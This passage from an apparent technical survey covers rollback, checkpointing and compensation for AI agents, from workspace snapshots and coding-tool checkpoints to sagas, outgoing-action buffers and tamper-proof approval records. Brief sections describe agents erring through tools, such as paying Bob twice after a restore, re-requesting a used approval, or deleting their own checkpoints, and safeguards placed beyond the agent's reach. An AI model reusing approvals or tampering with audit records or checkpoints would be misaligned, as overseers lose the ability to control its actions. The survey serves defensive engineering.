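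The restriction also rules out some useful repairs. An agent limited to the seven actions could not register a missing database user, which STRATUS did in one of the two AIOpsLab problems with that fault. Operators can add actions but must specify how to reverse or compensate for each one. Bindschaedler suggests that restricted actions and STRATUS's kind of undo could work together.

*ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) keeps only part of the undo design. Its system can add one copy of a program, slightly change a program's processor allowance, evict one pod or return a program to its previous version. For the first two actions only, it saves the earlier state and restores it automatically if pods stop being ready during an observation period. That period gives damage some time to appear, unlike STRATUS's immediate check. ARBITER requires approval for every action, but in the experiments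 a program approved any plan that had passed the safety checks, so the results don't show whether a human reviewer would catch a bad plan.

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes GuardedAct, which tries each repair on a digital twin, a working copy of the system. It allows the repair on the live system only if its confidence in a successful rollback exceeds a threshold that the operator sets. This condition resembles the safety filter rule. If the copy is accurate, a repair like the faulty version that reached severity 30 would fail on the copy without affecting customers.

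Evidence from live services is scarce. STRATUS, ARBITER and Bindschaedler's system all ran on test applications. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, classified studies of cloud reliability and scalability by the strongest type of evidence they used. Of the 1,003 studies whose evidence type was clear from the abstract, only 15.8% used data or deployments from production.

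### Time lost to failed attempts

Undo can restore settings, but it can't recover the time lost to a failed repair. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark in which faults keep arriving, includes two runs with the same fault, a bad program version that needed to be rolled back. In one run, an agent rolled it back three minutes after the fault appeared, and the service recovered within five more minutes. In the other, Claude Code identified the right service but first tried two useless configuration changes and an edit that a policy blocked. It began the correct rollback two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, too late for it to take effect.

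An agent can save time by stopping early. STRATUS spent between 22 and 35 minutes on each of the four AIOpsLab problems it failed to solve. As in the earlier example of a shop's restore time, the agent has to stop while an engineer still has time to repair the service, even if it has retries left. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) treats gathering more evidence, calling a person and doing nothing as options alongside repair.

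## Planarian and snapshots of a coding agent's workspace

STRATUS reverses a failed repair one command at a time. A coding agent does most of its work on a single machine, so a harness can instead save the state of the whole workspace and restore it later. *Planarian*, from September 2026, describes a system that can take such a snapshot after every tool call and adds only a few per cent to the running time. The checkpoints in most coding tools save only part of the workspace, so restoring one can produce a mixture that never existed, such as old source code with newly installed packages.

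### What a complete rollback restores

A rollback is complete if nothing from the abandoned attempt can affect the agent's later work. For a coding agent, a complete rollback involves five kinds of state.

| State | Example | Result if the rollback misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Source code, installed packages | The faulty change remains |
| Running processes | A web server for testing | The server keeps running the abandoned code from memory |
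| Conversation | Past commands and their results | The agent relies on changes that no longer exist |
| Persistent memory | Notes that the agent keeps between tasks | A wrong conclusion returns in a later task |
| Inference-server cache | Stored calculations about earlier text | Deleted text can still influence the model |

The inference server, which runs the language model, stores intermediate values for the text the model has already read so that it does not have to reprocess the whole conversation at every step. If the harness deletes an abandoned turn from the conversation but the server keeps the values for it, that turn can still affect the model's output.

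*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhang and Yang on seven families of open-weight models. In 25 of 63 cases, values left in the cache from abandoned text changed a decision that the text should not have affected. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a session open during the rollback, and less on those that reuse cached values only for exactly matching text. Customers of a commercial model often cannot inspect its cache, but their harness can resend the shortened conversation without the server's saved session.

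Some records have to survive a rollback. Suppose a person approves one deployment, the agent deploys, and the harness then restores an earlier checkpoint. If that erases the record that the agent has used the approval, the agent could deploy again without asking. Shah and Kathrotia therefore keep approvals and the audit log in a separate store that the agent cannot change.

### Copy-on-write and snapshots while the model thinks

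Copying a whole workspace after each command would take too long, so Planarian uses ZFS, a copy-on-write file system that stores files in blocks. A snapshot records which blocks make up the files at that moment without copying them. When the agent later changes a file, ZFS writes the new content to new blocks and keeps the old ones for the snapshot. If the agent changes 5 MB of a 10 GB workspace, both versions together need about 10.005 GB, instead of the 20 GB a full copy would require. Because the snapshot and the live files share most of their blocks, the user still needs a separate backup that the same failure would not destroy.

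Planarian saves the memory of running processes with a tool called CRIU. The operating system marks each page of memory that a process changes, so CRIU can save only the marked pages. After a restore, every page is marked as changed because CRIU has just rebuilt it, so the next snapshot would have to save all of them. Planarian avoids this by clearing the marks before the restored processes resume. In a test with 8 GB of memory, this made the first snapshot after a rollback 11 times as fast.

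Planarian takes each snapshot in five steps:

1. Wait for running tool calls to finish and hold back new ones.
2. Freeze every process in the agent's container.
3. Save the changed memory and take a snapshot of the files.
4. Note the current position in the log of requests to outside services.
5. Unfreeze the processes and let tool calls continue.

The freeze is necessary even between tool calls, because a test server in the container keeps running. If the server wrote to a file after Planarian saved its memory but before the file snapshot, the server's restored memory would not match its restored files.

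Between tool calls the model only generates text, so a snapshot taken then delays the agent only if it takes longer than the model does. If the model takes six seconds to generate each command, a half-second snapshot adds no delay, but an eight-second snapshot delays each command by two seconds, or more than three minutes over 100 commands.

### How much time the snapshots add

The researchers recorded an agent's commands once and replayed them separately with Planarian, with full snapshots, and with no snapshots, because a model may choose different commands each time it attempts a task. On nine system administration tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, Planarian added about 1% to the running time and full snapshots added 20%. On 16 tasks from DevOps-Gym that involved building and configuring software, Planarian added less than 3% and full snapshots added 59%. In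 the DevOps-Gym tasks, full snapshots and rollbacks took about 24 times as long as Planarian's, too long to finish while the model was thinking.

The full-snapshot system also used an ordinary file system without copy-on-write, so the comparison measures the combined benefit of Planarian's methods. The delays would grow with a faster model, because less of the work would overlap with the model's thinking time.

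*Planarian* uses video games to test whether an agent rolls back at the right moment, which replayed commands cannot show. The agent could return to an earlier snapshot after losing. Within 100 steps, in a Mario game, the agent scored 15 times as much as one without snapshots, and in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft it scored 1.4 times as much. Part of the gain came from the snapshots themselves, which affected the games' timing. An agent that took snapshots but could not roll back also scored higher than one without them. Programs that depend on exact timing may therefore behave differently under Planarian.

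An agent's commands run inside the container, while Planarian manages the snapshots from outside it. A mistaken delete command in the workspace should therefore leave the snapshots intact, unlike the backups at PocketOS. Planarian can also reverse some requests to outside services, such as database updates.

### AgentRewind and the memory of a failed attempt

After a rollback, Planarian keeps the conversation and adds a note describing the restored state and what happened after it last time. *AgentRewind*, from August 2026, rolls back both the conversation and the workspace files, and relies on a memory of failed attempts. When the agent is stuck, it reads a list of checkpoints, chooses one and writes the memory itself. AgentRewind does not restore running processes.

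The researchers tested AgentRewind on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering assignments, each with five to twelve requirements. After each submission, the agent learns only the first requirement it has not met. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the assignments when it simply kept working and 87.8% with AgentRewind.

One assignment shows where the gain can come from. The agent, running the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, had to repair a library for astronomical images and make a catalogue of test files, six of which were deliberately faulty and had to stay unchanged. The agent that kept working repaired the library, but then ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the faulty files with valid ones. It could not recreate the originals exactly and met nine of the ten requirements. An agent that restarted from the beginning after each failure recovered the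 files but lost its repairs each time, and it failed in all 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake, then returned to a checkpoint from just before the catalogue program ran. The checkpoint preserved the repairs, the memory recorded which setting to avoid, and the agent met all ten requirements.

The researchers also tested AgentRewind with one part removed at a time. Without the memory, the success rate with GPT-5.4 fell from 87.8% to 51.2%. When AgentRewind restored the conversation but not the files, the rate fell to 43.9%, below the 62.2% for an agent that never went back. An agent restored this way no longer knows about changes that are still in its workspace. When AgentRewind restored the files but not the conversation, the rate was 65.9%. This suggests that old results in the conversation can mislead the agent, although the experiment did not test Planarian's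 approach of adding a note about the restored state.

MettleBench suits AgentRewind because the benchmark's requirements depend on one another and the agent is told when it has failed. The gain was smaller on the full Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers designed, where the score rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. On MettleBench, the gain was also modest for short tasks and grew with task length. AgentRewind relies on a clear report of failure to detect that the agent is stuck, and in ordinary work the agent may not get one.

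### Checkpoints in current coding tools

Many coding tools let users return to an earlier point in a session. Claude Code saves the edits the agent makes with its file-editing tools, but not changes made by shell commands. Kiro's *Checkpoints and rewind* describes the same limit, which also applies to changes made by tools connected through MCP, a common interface between agents and other software. This is a serious gap because agents often change files through commands. In the YoloFS tests, for example, a formatting script deleted documentation that neither tool's checkpoints would have restored.

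A tool can make it possible to undo file changes made by shell commands by saving copies of the project folder. According to Cline's *Checkpoints*, Cline copies the project's files into a hidden Git repository after every tool use, whether the agent edited a file or ran a command. Gemini CLI's *Checkpointing* also describes a hidden repository, but the feature is off by default and saves a copy only before user-approved file edits. If a shell command damages files between two such edits, the latest copy may be missing recent work.

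Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes the checkpoints with the widest coverage, which include the agent's memory and the database. VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes* and GitHub's instructions for Copilot CLI, its command-line agent, describe checkpoints that cover files and conversation.

| Tool | When it saves | What its documentation says a restore leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | At each user prompt | Changes by shell commands and most subagents, most edits made outside the session, linked files |
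| Kiro | At each user prompt | Changes by shell commands and MCP tools |
| VS Code | Before each request | Effects of terminal commands, network requests, deployments and changes to external services |
| Copilot CLI | At each user prompt | Files over 10 MB, every file from a turn that changed more than 500, files the user has since edited |
| Gemini CLI | Before each approved file edit, if switched on | No exclusions listed |
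| Cline | After every tool use | No exclusions listed |
| Replit | At milestones in the agent's work | The development database unless the user selects it, and the production database |

The timing of snapshots matters as much as their coverage. If an agent works for three hours on one prompt, a tool that saves only at prompts can only return the user to the start, losing three hours of work. Cline would offer a restore point after each command, but its documentation warns that this can slow down very large projects and suggests turning checkpoints off if it does.

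Copilot CLI's 500-file limit leaves users without a fallback after very large changes, when they may need one most. If an agent renames something throughout a project and changes 600 files in one turn, the user cannot restore any of them from that turn's checkpoint.

Tools also differ in how they treat a user's own edits. If the user corrects a file after the agent has changed it, Kiro overwrites the correction when it restores the file. Copilot CLI skips such a file, which preserves the correction but leaves a mixture of old and new files that may not work together. GitHub's instructions describe this behaviour, but a warning on the same page says that rewinding reverts the entire workspace, including manual edits. The warning may be left over from an older release, because another version of the page describes only the whole-workspace behaviour. A user can check by trying a restore in a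 folder of test files.

By default, Replit's rollback restores the code but not the database. This protects recent data, but if the agent has renamed a column, the restored code will use the old name and fail. Restoring the production database requires a separate procedure.

Files and conversation can similarly become mismatched. Gemini CLI has a separate rewind command, which does not reverse manual edits or changes made by its shell tool. According to its documentation, users who revert only the code may need to tell the model that the files have changed. Several tools also let users rewind the conversation and keep the files, which is useful when only the discussion went wrong. However, the agent may then be unaware of its own changes, as in the AgentRewind test where success fell to 43.9%.

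According to *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI's Codex CLI had no production-ready undo in April 2026, and OpenAI had removed an experimental one. Vaughan recommends using Git instead. Cursor has checkpoints, but in an older version of its documentation it told users to rely on them only for the agent's changes and to use Git for permanent history.

Checkpoints can also disappear or preserve something the user wanted to remove. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes them about 30 days after the last checkpoint. Gemini CLI stores its hidden repository in the user's home directory, where an agent with an unrestricted shell could delete it. Cline saves even files that Git does not track, which often contain passwords, so a password deleted from the project may remain in an old checkpoint.

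Cline's documentation says that with checkpoints "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero" and recommends them for letting the agent work without approval at each step. This is reasonable for project files but does not apply to a command that changes a live server.

### Undoing one early change and keeping later ones

Restoring a checkpoint undoes every change made after it. Claude Code's developer guide gives the example of a first prompt that reorganizes a file and a second that adds tests. The user can remove only the tests by returning to the second prompt's checkpoint, but no checkpoint removes the reorganization without also removing the tests.

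Git can remove only the early change by applying that commit's diff in reverse, which usually works if later commits changed different lines. The result may still be broken, for instance if later code uses a function that the early commit added, so the tests need to run again afterward.

*EVOUNDO* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies selective undo for agents that modify their own harness, for example by changing settings or adding tools. Suppose an agent raises a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds. The harness has to record the old value before the change, because the new value does not reveal it. If there was no time limit before, undo has to delete the setting. EvoUndo has a language model write one program that records what is needed and another that reverses the change, then tests both from many starting states.

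In each of 300 test tasks, a legitimate change followed an earlier one, and the undo had to reverse the first change, keep the second and alter nothing else. In one setting, the two changes affected different parts of the harness, such as a configuration value and then the list of tools. In the other, they affected different items in the same part.

| Method | Successes when the changes affected different parts | Successes when they affected the same part |
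|---|---|---|
| Full snapshot | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Snapshot of only the values that the first change touched | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| EvoUndo | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

The full snapshot was bound to fail because restoring it always removes the second change. The limited snapshot succeeds when the changes are separate, but it can fail when both modify the same structure. Suppose a harness passes each request through filters A and B, in that order. The first change puts F at the front and the second adds G at the end, giving F, A, B, G. Undoing the first change should leave A, B, G, but if the limited snapshot saved the whole list, restoring it gives A, B and loses G.

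EvoUndo never succeeded where the limited snapshot failed, so the snapshot, which is simpler, is the better choice when the harness can list and copy the affected values. Sah and colleagues designed EvoUndo for cases where a direct copy is impossible or not enough, but this test does not show that it works better there. The test also used small harness states held in memory, so its success rates may not carry over to source code.

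Another of their experiments tested whether changes an agent makes to itself can be undone. A model proposed changes for 600 tasks, and 478 achieved their purpose. Of those, 197 (41%) came with an undo that failed the tests. When the model could use only a basic set of undo operations, feedback from the tests repaired none of the 197. With extra operations, including ones for ordered lists, files and network connections, the same kind of feedback repaired 180. An agent that can make a change may therefore lack the tools to reverse it.

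The number of test states mattered too. On 300 new tasks, when Sah and colleagues first approved an undo after trying it in two sample states, 16.8% of results were false approvals. With 20 states they saw none, but the share of tasks that ended with a working undo fell from 49.7% to 35.0%, partly because the stricter test rejected some reliable programs.

### When a restore or merge is safe

Even a perfect copy of the workspace can be unsafe to restore if the agent has used an approval since the copy was made. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for one purchase and then restores the checkpoint to compare another supplier. The restored workspace has no record of the approval, so the agent may request it again.

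Their solution is a record that the agent cannot edit. It links the repeated request to the original approval, so the runtime (the trusted software that controls the agent's tool calls) reuses that approval instead of issuing a second one. A list of calls and approvals without these links would not be enough, because the words "approve purchase" do not show whether two requests concern the same laptop. Zheng and colleagues prove that two records with the same calls and approvals can require opposite decisions if the links differ.

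The same problem arises when an agent forks its work (starts a separate branch from a checkpoint) or merges two branches. Before any of these operations, a checker lists every way the task could still finish within the rules, then removes any that could leave a required result with no safe way to finish. If none remain, the runtime refuses the operation and gives a proof that no safe way exists. Otherwise it allows exactly those that remain. The method resembles the viability kernel calculation and also produces the largest safe set.

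Two plans that are each safe can be impossible to combine. Suppose a company's normal procedure is to get approval and then deploy, while its emergency procedure is to deploy and then file a report. A merged task has to keep both procedures available but contains only one deployment. If the agent deploys first, it can no longer follow the normal procedure, and if the runtime blocks deployment until approval, the agent can't follow the emergency procedure. The checker therefore rejects the merge.

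Zheng and colleagues verified the core of the checker with the proof assistant Lean. The guarantee holds only if every tool call passes through the runtime and the possible calls and their order are known in advance. A purchasing process can meet these conditions, but a coding agent with a shell may write a new command at every step. A harness could use the checker for a few important actions, such as deployments, and rely on snapshots for file edits.

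As with a safety filter, the result of a check can become outdated before the action, for example if another branch uses the approval. The runtime therefore checks the record again immediately before the restore and switches to the new rules in a single step, so every tool call falls entirely under either the old rules or the new ones.

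## The payment made twice and effects that no snapshot restores

A user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent generates a reference number, sends the transfer and then asks another service to confirm the receipt. That service returns a malformed reply, which crashes the agent, and the harness restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent now has no record of the payment, so it sends the transfer again with a new reference number. The bank treats this as a separate payment, and Bob receives $1,000.

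*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of restore with a simulated bank that could recognize repeated reference numbers. The agent was Claude Code, running the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. It paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten without one. No snapshot of the agent's machine could reverse a payment made outside it. The bank's duplicate check could have caught the second payment, but the restore erased the reference number that the check needed.

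### Why a retry needs the same identifier

A program that sends a request and gets no reply cannot tell whether the request failed or only the reply was lost. Many services therefore let the program attach an identifier to each request. The server stores the result under that identifier, and if the same identifier arrives again, the server returns the stored result instead of making the payment again.

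Ordinary software can save the identifier before the first attempt and then resend exactly the same request. A language model writes the request again, and if the request needs a unique identifier, the model will probably make up a new one. Zheng and colleagues point out that small rounding differences on graphics processors can change a model's output, so turning off random sampling does not guarantee identical text.

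An ordinary program would make the same mistake if it generated a random identifier after its checkpoint and lost it in the restore. The simplest remedy is for the harness to assign an identifier to each payment the user requests, store it where a restore cannot remove it, and attach it to every attempt. An identifier based only on the payee and the amount would be too broad, because if the user owed Bob $500 for each of two invoices, the bank would ignore the second payment.

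### Repeated tool calls in 12 agent frameworks

Zheng and colleagues also collected reports of unintended effects from tool calls in 12 agent frameworks and coding tools, and list at least 45 problems, with at least one for each product. In LangGraph, tools ran again when a paused agent resumed. CrewAI resent emails, and retries in n8n charged customers repeatedly. Rewinding a session in Google's Agent Development Kit does not undo effects outside the session, according to Google's documentation. None of the 12 products guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

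These reports show that repeated calls are a common problem, but they don't show how often the calls happen or how many involve a new identifier. Some of the reports describe other faults, such as an undo in Cursor that also reverted unrelated agents' work.

Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy, also called ACRFence, that keeps a log of irreversible tool calls outside the agent. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. It ignores details that normally change, such as reference numbers and times, and checks those that express the user's intention, such as the amount and the recipient. If the call matches an earlier one, ACRFence returns the recorded reply without repeating the call. If the call differs, for instance because it names another recipient, ACRFence blocks it until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of work.

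Zheng and colleagues tested the problem but not this remedy. The model that ACRFence uses to compare tool calls could mistake the payment for Bob's second invoice for a repeat of the first. ACRFence would then return the old receipt, and the agent would report an unpaid invoice as paid. A harness that assigns one identifier per invoice avoids this guess, but unlike ACRFence, it needs setup for each tool to identify which calls are payments and which invoice each one belongs to.

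### Output that has to wait

Research on recovering from computer crashes has an older rule for this problem. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, explains that before a system sends output to the outside world, it must make sure it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later. The paper's examples are a printer, which cannot take back a printed character, and a cash machine, which cannot take back money it has dispensed.

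A harness could follow this rule by saving a checkpoint after the agent writes the transfer request but before the request is sent. A restore would then bring back the request with its original reference number. Another method is to log all unpredictable events and replay them in their original order. For an agent, those events include the model's replies, so the harness would reuse the recorded replies instead of querying the model again.

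Both methods work for crashes, where the goal is to return to the state just before the failure. But agents also go back deliberately, as AgentRewind does when an approach has failed. Saving the state that produced an email does not help if the agent later decides that the whole plan was wrong. For deliberate rollback, the harness has to hold output until nobody will want to abandon the state that produced it. It cannot guarantee this in advance, so it needs a check for whether the work is good enough to release.

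### Reversible, compensable and final actions

Holding back every action would stop most agents from working. How long an action should wait depends on what can be done about it afterwards.

| Kind of action | Example | If the task later fails | When to carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Saving a draft itinerary in the workspace | Restore the earlier file | At any time |
| Compensable | Reserving a hotel room that has a cancellation fee | Cancel the room and pay the fee | Once the harness knows how to cancel it |
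| Final | Emailing the itinerary to the traveller | Send a correction | After every step that might fail |

A reversible action can become irreversible over time. For example, a hotel may allow cancellation until the day before arrival and then charge the full price. If the agent's task is still running when that deadline passes, the reservation becomes final without any further action by the agent. The harness should record the deadline along with the reservation.

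### Sagas and a trip whose third booking fails

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed a way to undo a series of compensable steps. They were concerned with database transactions that take hours or days. A transaction normally takes effect completely or not at all, and databases usually ensure this by locking the data it uses until it finishes. A long transaction can therefore keep everyone else waiting. A saga splits it into shorter transactions T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, which release their data as they finish. The programmer also writes a compensating transaction Cᵢ for each step Tᵢ except the last. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

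T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁ for some j from 0 to n − 1.

Suppose an agent books a trip, and the hotel charges $30 for cancellations:

1. T₁ books a flight for $400.
2. T₂ reserves a hotel room for $300.
3. T₃ tries to rent a car, but none is available.
4. C₂ cancels the room, and the hotel refunds $270.
5. C₁ cancels the flight, and the airline refunds $400.

The failed rental needs no compensation because it changed nothing. The traveller has no bookings and has lost $30. Compensating in reverse order matters when a later step depends on an earlier one. For example, if the hotel discounted the room because of the flight, cancelling the flight first might lead the hotel to raise the price of a room the agent is about to cancel.

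Compensation and restoring a snapshot give different results when other people have used the system in the meantime. Suppose the flight had 50 reservations, the agent's booking made it 51, and four other passengers then booked, making 55. Restoring the old count of 50 would lose the four later reservations. Garcia-Molina and Salem explain that C₁ should instead subtract one from the current count, which gives 54.

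The last step needs no compensation if its success also ends the saga. The agent can therefore include one irreversible action, such as the email to the traveller, as long as it comes last, as in a staged commit. With two irreversible actions, the first may succeed and the second fail, and no order of steps prevents this.

Recovery also depends on the code for the compensations. After a crash, a conventional database can undo an unfinished transaction from its own log, but recovering a saga requires the program that cancels the hotel booking. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest storing each compensation in the database before the step it reverses takes effect. An agent's harness should likewise store the booking reference and cancellation credentials in advance, and keep them where the agent cannot delete them.

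### Compensation from a log of tool calls

The programmer of a saga knows the steps in advance, but an agent often chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, therefore build the saga from a log while the agent works. Their software, RAC, records the inputs and result of every tool call. When a call fails, RAC does the following:

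1. Retry the call if the fault seems temporary.
2. If that fails, ask a language model to find another tool that could do the job.
3. If that fails too, run the compensations for all completed calls in reverse order.
4. Add a summary of what happened to the agent's context.

The summary has the same purpose as the note that Planarian adds after a rollback. Ordinary code carries out the rollback, so the agent does not have to remember which bookings to cancel. Developers can specify in advance that the tool for cancelling a flight reverses the tool for booking one. Otherwise RAC uses a language model to find the matching tool, and the model may pick the wrong one.

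If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is reasonable for a tool that displays text, but an email cannot be unsent, so RAC would handle irreversible actions, the most dangerous kind, as if they were harmless. A safer harness would require developers to label every tool as harmless, reversible, compensable or final, and would ask a person before using an unlabelled one.

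Perera and colleagues tested RAC on a group booking in which an agent books flights for three people one by one. The third booking always fails, so the agent has to cancel the first two. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC left no bookings behind in two of three runs. An ordinary agent failed all three, even when its instructions explained how to recover. But RAC also failed all three runs with OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.4. Three runs per model are too few to compare the models, but they show that RAC can leave bookings behind even in a simple case.

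RAC also ran an average of 15 compensations per group booking with Gemini, although two cancellations would have been enough for a single attempt. The agent may have booked and cancelled the same flights repeatedly. The problem was much worse in SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans the whole task in advance. Perera and colleagues had to repair its published code to run it. On a scheduling task with no solution, and without the usual limits, it made 34,000 unnecessary compensations before stopping. In a real travel system every cancellation might carry a fee, so the harness should limit cancellations as well as retries.

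### When later steps have already used the result

RAC undoes the whole task, which can waste a lot of good work. Undoing only the part that failed keeps more of that work, but later steps may depend on the part being undone. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that reads three people's calendars, lists the times when all are free, then picks one and sends invitations. If the calendar data turn out to be old, the harness can restore the first part of the task and produce a new list. But the three people already have invitations, perhaps for a time that is not on the new list.

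DART checks for this before it restores anything. It first identifies which part of the task failed, including which repetition if the agent has done the same kind of work several times. It then looks for the latest checkpoint of that part that meets two conditions:

- No completed later step has used results that the restore would remove.
- The restore would not cross an effect that the developers have marked as irreversible.

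If there is no such checkpoint, DART reruns the whole task instead of restoring part of it. It would do this in the calendar example, because the second part has used the list.

Yang and colleagues tested tasks in which later steps depended on work already completed. Going back to the start of the failed part never succeeded, while DART always succeeded and repeated only one or two actions. Rerunning the whole task also succeeded but repeated 16 to 29 actions. In a wider check of 47 recoveries, DART allowed 35 partial restores and blocked 12. The researchers found no unnecessary blocks among the 12 and no unsafe restores among the 35, though the latter result is compatible with a true rate of unsafe restores of up to 10%.

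DART works only on visible failures, such as tool errors or timeouts. Old calendar data usually cause neither, so somebody would have to notice the mistake before DART could act. Developers also have to specify in advance where each part of a task ends and which effects are irreversible.

The complete rerun is a weak fallback when the agent has already acted on the outside world. Yang and colleagues call it always safe, but rerunning the scheduling task would send a second set of invitations unless the harness reused the original request identifiers. Even then, the calendar service might return the old invitations when the agent tried to send new times. The harness would first need to run a compensating action, such as cancelling the meeting.

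### Holding outgoing actions until a check passes

An outgoing-action buffer stores emails, payments and other final actions until the harness decides to release or discard them. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines such a buffer with compensation. When an agent using Atomix books a trip, the hotel and flight reservations go through immediately, because the agent needs the real confirmations and can cancel the reservations later. The email to the traveller waits in the buffer, and the agent receives a message that it is queued. If every booking succeeds, Atomix sends the email. If one fails, Atomix discards the email and cancels the reservations in reverse order.

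Atomix also waits for other agents that are working on the same data. It numbers the transactions in order. For each resource r, such as a customer's order, it keeps a number called the frontier. The frontier reaches e only after every transaction numbered below e that touches r has finished. A transaction T with number e(T) may commit only if

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or changed.

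Suppose transaction 7 cancels an order while transaction 8 changes its delivery address and prepares an email about the change. Transaction 8 has to wait until transaction 7 finishes, when the frontier for that order reaches 8. Atomix then detects that the order has changed since transaction 8 read it. It discards the email, so the customer isn't sent a new delivery address for a cancelled order, and retries transaction 8 using the order's cancelled state.

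Mohammadi and colleagues tested the buffer on tasks that should have ended without sending a message. They tested five reasons for this, including a failed tool call, a timeout and a change by another agent, 100 times each.

| Method | Unwanted messages sent in 500 trials |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation after sending | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and repeating the work | 200 |
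| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool labelled wrongly | 300 |

All the methods with a correctly labelled email tool also delivered the 500 messages they should have sent, so Atomix did not get its result by blocking everything. Two other methods that held messages back also sent no unwanted messages, so the benefit comes mainly from waiting. Atomix's advantage over those two methods is that it needs less code for each tool. The last row shows how much the result depends on the labels, because Atomix sends email immediately if a developer labels it as reversible.

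Lost replies remain difficult to handle even with these protections. Mohammadi and colleagues gave each tool call a 10% chance of a simulated fault in which the tool acted but its reply never arrived. On 30 customer-service tasks, the agent finished 63% cleanly with Atomix, 57% by restoring checkpoints and 30% without protection. Atomix and checkpoints differed by only two tasks.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's whole task before releasing anything. Suppose an agent investigating a service failure reads logs that contain a password for another system, summarizes them and prepares a message for the team's chat. Reading the logs and sending a message are both normal, so separate checks might allow each one. Cordon tracks which results went into the message and can stop it if the password, or something derived from it, would reach people who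 should not have it. Until the check is done, Cordon holds file changes in a separate copy of the workspace and outgoing messages in an "effect outbox".

Each entry in the outbox has its own request identifier and a record of whether Cordon has sent it. After a crash, Cordon resends a message only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise it leaves the matter for a person to investigate. Under this rule, the transfer to Bob could be a few hours late, but Cordon would not send it twice.

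Cordon stopped all 45 test tasks designed to end in a harmful action before the action took effect. Simplified versions of existing defences, each tried on the kind of case it was meant to address, stopped 14. Chen and colleagues designed the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the result is weak evidence about other risks. Cordon and Atomix can control only actions that pass through them, so a script that sends email directly would bypass the buffer.

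### The cost of waiting

On the same 45 tasks, the average time was 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with it when the test approved every action, an increase of about 23%. When the test rejected risky actions, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because many tasks ended early. The approvals followed a fixed policy, so they came much faster than a busy manager's would.

The delay for a single message can be much longer than these averages. If an agent prepares an email five minutes into a 40-minute task and the check comes at the end, the email goes out 35 minutes late. That is acceptable for an itinerary but perhaps not for a warning that a payment service has failed. The price of a ticket may also rise while the purchase is on hold.

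Some actions cannot wait until the end of the task because the agent needs their results to continue. In the simulated software company, for example, the agent needed a colleague's answer. If the harness had held the question until the task was complete, the task could never have finished. An agent also cannot use the ticket number from a purchase that is still in the buffer.

The harness can solve this by dividing the task into smaller units and releasing each one after its own check. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend grouping only the effects that must succeed or fail together. For the question to the colleague, the harness could check the recipient, send the message and then let the task continue. But the message would then be final before anyone knows whether the rest of the task will succeed.

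### Compensations that fail or come too late

A compensation is a request to another system, so it can fail too. If each cancellation works 98% of the time, independently of the others, a large booking that needs five cancellations will be fully cancelled about 90% of the time. A refund can also succeed even though its reply is lost. If the agent then sends another refund request with a new identifier, the shop pays the customer twice. Compensations therefore need stored identifiers as much as the original actions do.

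The harness also needs a rule for what happens after one compensation fails. RAC's published procedure stops the rollback and returns an error. If the hotel's cancellation service were down, RAC would never try to cancel the flight, and the traveller would pay for both. Continuing the rollback would be better for independent bookings, but could cause further trouble if the hotel's price depends on the flight. Atomix marks failed compensations as unresolved and reports them to an operator, who can telephone the hotel. This works only if the operator sees the report while the hotel still accepts cancellations.

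Other people may act before the compensation runs. Suppose the agent briefly reserves the last seat on a flight, and another traveller buys a train ticket because the flight looks full. Cancelling the reservation frees the seat but does not refund the train ticket. Sagas expose unfinished work by design, because otherwise others would have to wait for the whole saga to finish. Atomix has the same limitation for reservations that it makes immediately.

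Programs that exchange messages can sometimes deal with this by rolling back together. Elnozahy and colleagues explain that when a sender returns to a point before it sent a message, the receiver must also return to a point before it received the message. This can force further programs to roll back, sometimes all the way to the start. A bank's customers will not roll back with the software, so if Bob has already spent the extra $500, the user may have to wait for him to repay it.

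Nobody can make a person forget an email. If the email gave the wrong meeting time, a correction that arrives before the meeting may be enough. If it revealed a password, changing the password makes the old one useless. If it revealed somebody's medical history, there is nothing comparable to change, so the harness should hold such a message until a person has checked the content and the recipient.

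## Leave No Trace and learning to return before acting

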